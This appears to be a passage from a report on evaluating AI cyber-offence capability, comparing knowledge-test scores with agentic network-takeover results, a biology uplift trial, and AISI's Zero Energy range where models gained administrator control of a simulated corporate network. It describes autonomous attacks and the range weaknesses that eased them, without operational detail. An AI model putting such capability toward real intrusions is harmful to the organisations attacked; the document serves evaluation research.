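DefenderBench gave the same 21 models a knowledge test (its 500 CTIBench questions) and two agentic tests. In each agentic test, the model has up to 100 actions to take over a simulated network. One network is a regular chain of 12 machines and the other has a less predictable layout. The table shows some of the results, with the average share of machines taken over in the two networks.

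| Model | Knowledge test | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 78.2 | 88% |
| o1-preview | 77.4 | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.2 | 100% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 71.0 | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.2 | 17% |
| o1-mini | 37.4 | 50% |
| Agent that acts at random | 25.0 | 21% |

Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.57, so models that know more tend to take over more machines. One exception is OpenAI's o1-preview, which came second on the knowledge test but did worse in the networks than an agent that acts at random. Without o1-preview, o1-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, the correlation rises to 0.86. Some of the exceptions may be measurement errors. For example, o1-mini scored lower on the knowledge test than a Llama model with one billion parameters, which scored 50.6. o1-mini is unlikely to know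 less about security than that model, and a model that often gives its answers in the wrong format would get a similar score.

Even a high correlation between scores on the two tests wouldn't prove that security knowledge makes models better at attacking, because general ability could raise both scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 comes in three sizes, which scored 64, 74 and 74 on the knowledge test and took over 17, 50 and 67 per cent of the machines. Larger models are better at most things, so they would score higher on both tests even if the facts in the questions didn't help them attack the networks.

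Comparing models with similar knowledge scores reduces the influence of general ability. Among the nine models that scored 72 or more on the knowledge test, the rank correlation is only 0.05, or 0.33 without o1-preview. The true relationship may be stronger, because a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation and nine models is a small sample. A cleaner test would be to train the same model with and without security texts and compare the two versions in the networks. O'Brien and colleagues made such pairs for biology and compared the models' answers to questions.

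#### CAIBench

CAIBench has both kinds of score for only four models.

| Model | SecEval (knowledge) | CyberMetric (knowledge) | Cybench (agentic) | Cyber ranges (agentic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 72% | 89% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 78% | 88% | 14% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 87% | 28% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71% | 88% | 10% | Not given |

The models score almost the same on CyberMetric, but the best model on Cybench solved three times as many tasks as the worst. GPT-5 ranks last on both knowledge tests but first on the cyber ranges. The model alias0 leads on SecEval but solved less than half as many Cybench tasks as alias1.

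Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowing about security does not imply being able to attack or defend. The rankings give this some support. Their main comparison, between scores of 70 to 89 per cent on knowledge and 20 to 50 per cent on execution, supports it much less, because the scores depend on how hard the builders made the items. On the basic capture-the-flag tasks, the models scored between 45 and 75 per cent, which overlaps with the knowledge scores. A team could close or reverse the gap by writing harder knowledge questions, without any change in the models.

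The rankings are uncertain too. A three-point difference on Cybench is about one task, and CAIBench has only ten cyber ranges, so GPT-5's lead over alias1 on them may be due to a single range. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias0 and alias1.

Results from the two suites suggest that a low knowledge score predicts agentic performance better than a high one does. Of the six DefenderBench models that scored below 65 on the knowledge test, all except o1-mini took over about a fifth of the machines or fewer. Models that scored above 65 took over anywhere from 13 to 100 per cent. Evaluators could use a knowledge test to screen out weak models quickly, provided they check for formatting failures first, but they can't use a high score to judge whether a model is safe or dangerous.

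### Using knowledge questions to explain a failure

An agentic attempt can fail for many reasons, and a few well-chosen questions can narrow them down. Suppose a model logs in to the online shop and spends two million tokens exploring it without reading the other customer's record. The evaluator can ask the model, outside the task, to describe the kinds of mistake that let one customer see another's data. If it can't, it probably lacked the knowledge. If it can, the evaluator can show it a page from the shop and ask what it would test next. A model that answers both questions well but still fails the task may have trouble with planning, with its tools or with keeping track of what it has tried.

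In a second experiment, the evaluator checks whether missing knowledge caused the failures by adding a short explanation of the flaw to the instruction and running the task again. If the success rate rises from 10 to 60 per cent, missing knowledge was a large part of the problem, although the explanation also shows the model where to concentrate. If the rate stays at 10 per cent, the model is failing for another reason.

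In DefenderBench, Zhang and colleagues gave models the web pages behind the knowledge questions, and three of the models gained between 22 and 27 points on a sample of 100 questions. An agent that can look things up may need to remember much less than its knowledge score suggests. On the network tasks, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before acting raised its average from 56 to 73 per cent without giving it new information. The same request lowered Llama 3.1 70B's average from 61 to 45 per cent, so a prompt that helps one model may not help another.

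### The laboratory trial

The best evidence for the last premise would be that scores predict what happens outside the test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The team gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to language models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group.

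The team chose models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for their results on knowledge tests in virology, laboratory protocols and cloning. Leading models were already outperforming experts on such tests. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the participants with models would complete the three core tasks, against 12 per cent of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2 per cent (four people) and 6.6 per cent (five people).

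The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6 per cent, the rate with models could be from about 1.6 to 17 per cent. The trial therefore can't establish that the models made no difference. So few people finished that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results slightly favour the language models. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. After seeing the data, the team fitted a hierarchical model combining the tasks and estimated that using language models multiplies the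 success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

#### Where the prediction failed

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between results on the knowledge tests and in the laboratory. First, experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. Second, participants may have got less out of the models than they could have. Two-fifths of those with models never uploaded a picture to one. However, participants who used the models more were not clearly better at cell culture.

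The transcripts show a third reason, which applies only to the DNA assembly task. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants' trouble with DNA assembly therefore came partly from the models' answers, as well as from their own ability to use them.

The trial is therefore evidence against using a high knowledge score to predict large gains for beginners. It can't show whether higher-scoring models help more than lower-scoring ones, because everyone in the first group could use the same set of models. To test that, researchers would have to assign people at random to a lower-scoring or a higher-scoring model.

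The trial also used mid-2025 models, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, because both the models and people's skill in using them have since changed. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which someone working alone would have to do.

In cybersecurity, a model can carry out an attack itself, so the beginner's practical skill and judgement matter less. The fourth premise, that the network in the test resembles a real one, therefore matters more.

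### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three parts, for general business, administration and research, each with its own directory of accounts and permissions. Its protections include a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrator control of the research part.

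| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on this network, so the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its success rate has a lower bound of 76 per cent.

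AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Even the network's builders misjudged how hard it would be for a model, which is a reason to be cautious about difficulty ratings based only on expert opinion.

#### How the range differed from a real attack

Help Net Security lists many differences between Zero Energy and a real network. The effects in the table are inferences from how each difference would change an attacker's work.

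| Difference | Likely effect on the models' task |
|---|---|
| A router fault let the models reach protected internal services from the start | Easier |
| No security team, human or AI, responded to alarms | Easier |
| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off | Easier |
| The systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards | Easier than at a company that patches promptly |
| There were no staff to deceive and no neglected old systems | Harder |
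| The models had no internet connection and no human help | Harder |
| The network was small and used no cloud services | Unclear |

These effects don't cancel out neatly, but the comparison between models holds despite all of them if GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same version of the range. It would then have had the same head start as the newer models, and it still failed.

The runs also still support the claim that the two Astra models can take over a small, hardened network from the inside. AISI describes the faulty starting point as "assumed compromise", the usual term for a test that begins as if the attacker had already got in. Security companies run such tests deliberately. But the runs don't show that the models could have got that far from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

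The test doesn't show that the models could evade a security team, as Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned. Even the faster model's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give defenders a long time to notice an intruder. The test doesn't measure how many runs they would have stopped.

The safeguards that AISI switched off for the test may keep these capabilities from the public only temporarily. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach similar capabilities during 2027, because AISI has found that they trail the frontier by four to six months.

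Haigh's estimate goes further than the test. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He bases this on what the centre sees in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports his remark that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This is a reasonable account of how the fourth premise could hold for companies with weak defences and nobody monitoring their networks, but it does not apply to a company with a good security team.

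#### Whether the capability changes outcomes

Incident records so far contain little evidence of attacks like those on Zero Energy, where the models devised new techniques. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the National Cyber Security Centre handled 337 incidents in its latest reporting year, and most of the successful attacks used familiar weaknesses. The centre observed no AI use that enabled a new class of attack, and it expects AI mainly to speed up existing methods and let attackers use them on a larger scale.

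If that is right, cost per success may be a better guide to future harm than the hardest task a model can solve. A criminal who can cheaply try a thousand poorly maintained networks doesn't need to invent anything. But we can't tell from the records what the newest models will change. The reporting year ended on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI was still describing Astra as an upcoming model that month. Investigators may also fail to recognise that an attacker used AI.

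### The case for simplified tests

Small tasks remain useful alongside ranges and real systems, partly because evaluators can have many more of them. AISI can run 95 narrow tasks many times, whereas Zero Energy took five months to build and provides only one network. When a model fails a narrow task, the evaluator also has a much better idea of which skill it lacked.

Simple and realistic tests also sometimes agree. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at three levels of realism. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks in simulated settings, GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierCyber, which uses real systems, the average rose from 14 to 63 per cent on challenges rated Easy, from 15 to 30 on Medium and from 17 to 39 on Hard, while neither model solved an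 Elite challenge. Irregular also found GPT-6 Astra stronger on small, well-defined tasks, so those tasks alone would have put the two models in the right order. This is weak evidence that simple tests can rank models of similar ability, since the gap between these two is large.

The FrontierCyber results also show a drawback of realistic tasks, which is that they make unexpected scores harder to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three lower difficulty bands, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Either Irregular's ratings don't capture what is difficult for models, or chance and the mix of challenges hid a real difference in difficulty. If the evaluators had built the tasks themselves, they could have changed one feature at a time to find out.

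A simplified test gives the strongest evidence when it is easier than reality and the model fails. A model that can't take over a network without defenders is very unlikely to take over the same network with them, provided the evaluator has given it suitable tools and a large enough budget. If the model succeeds, the result supports only a claim about undefended networks. When a test is harder than reality, success is more informative than failure. Zero Energy was easier than reality in some ways and harder in others, so neither rule applies to it as a whole.

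The opposite extreme is to test models on a system that people use. For two weeks, AISI had models search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. The models and AISI's staff found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The environment was clearly realistic, and the exercise led to useful repairs. But it didn't produce a success rate that another evaluator could try to reproduce, because nobody knows how many mistakes the platform contained and AISI's engineers worked alongside the models.
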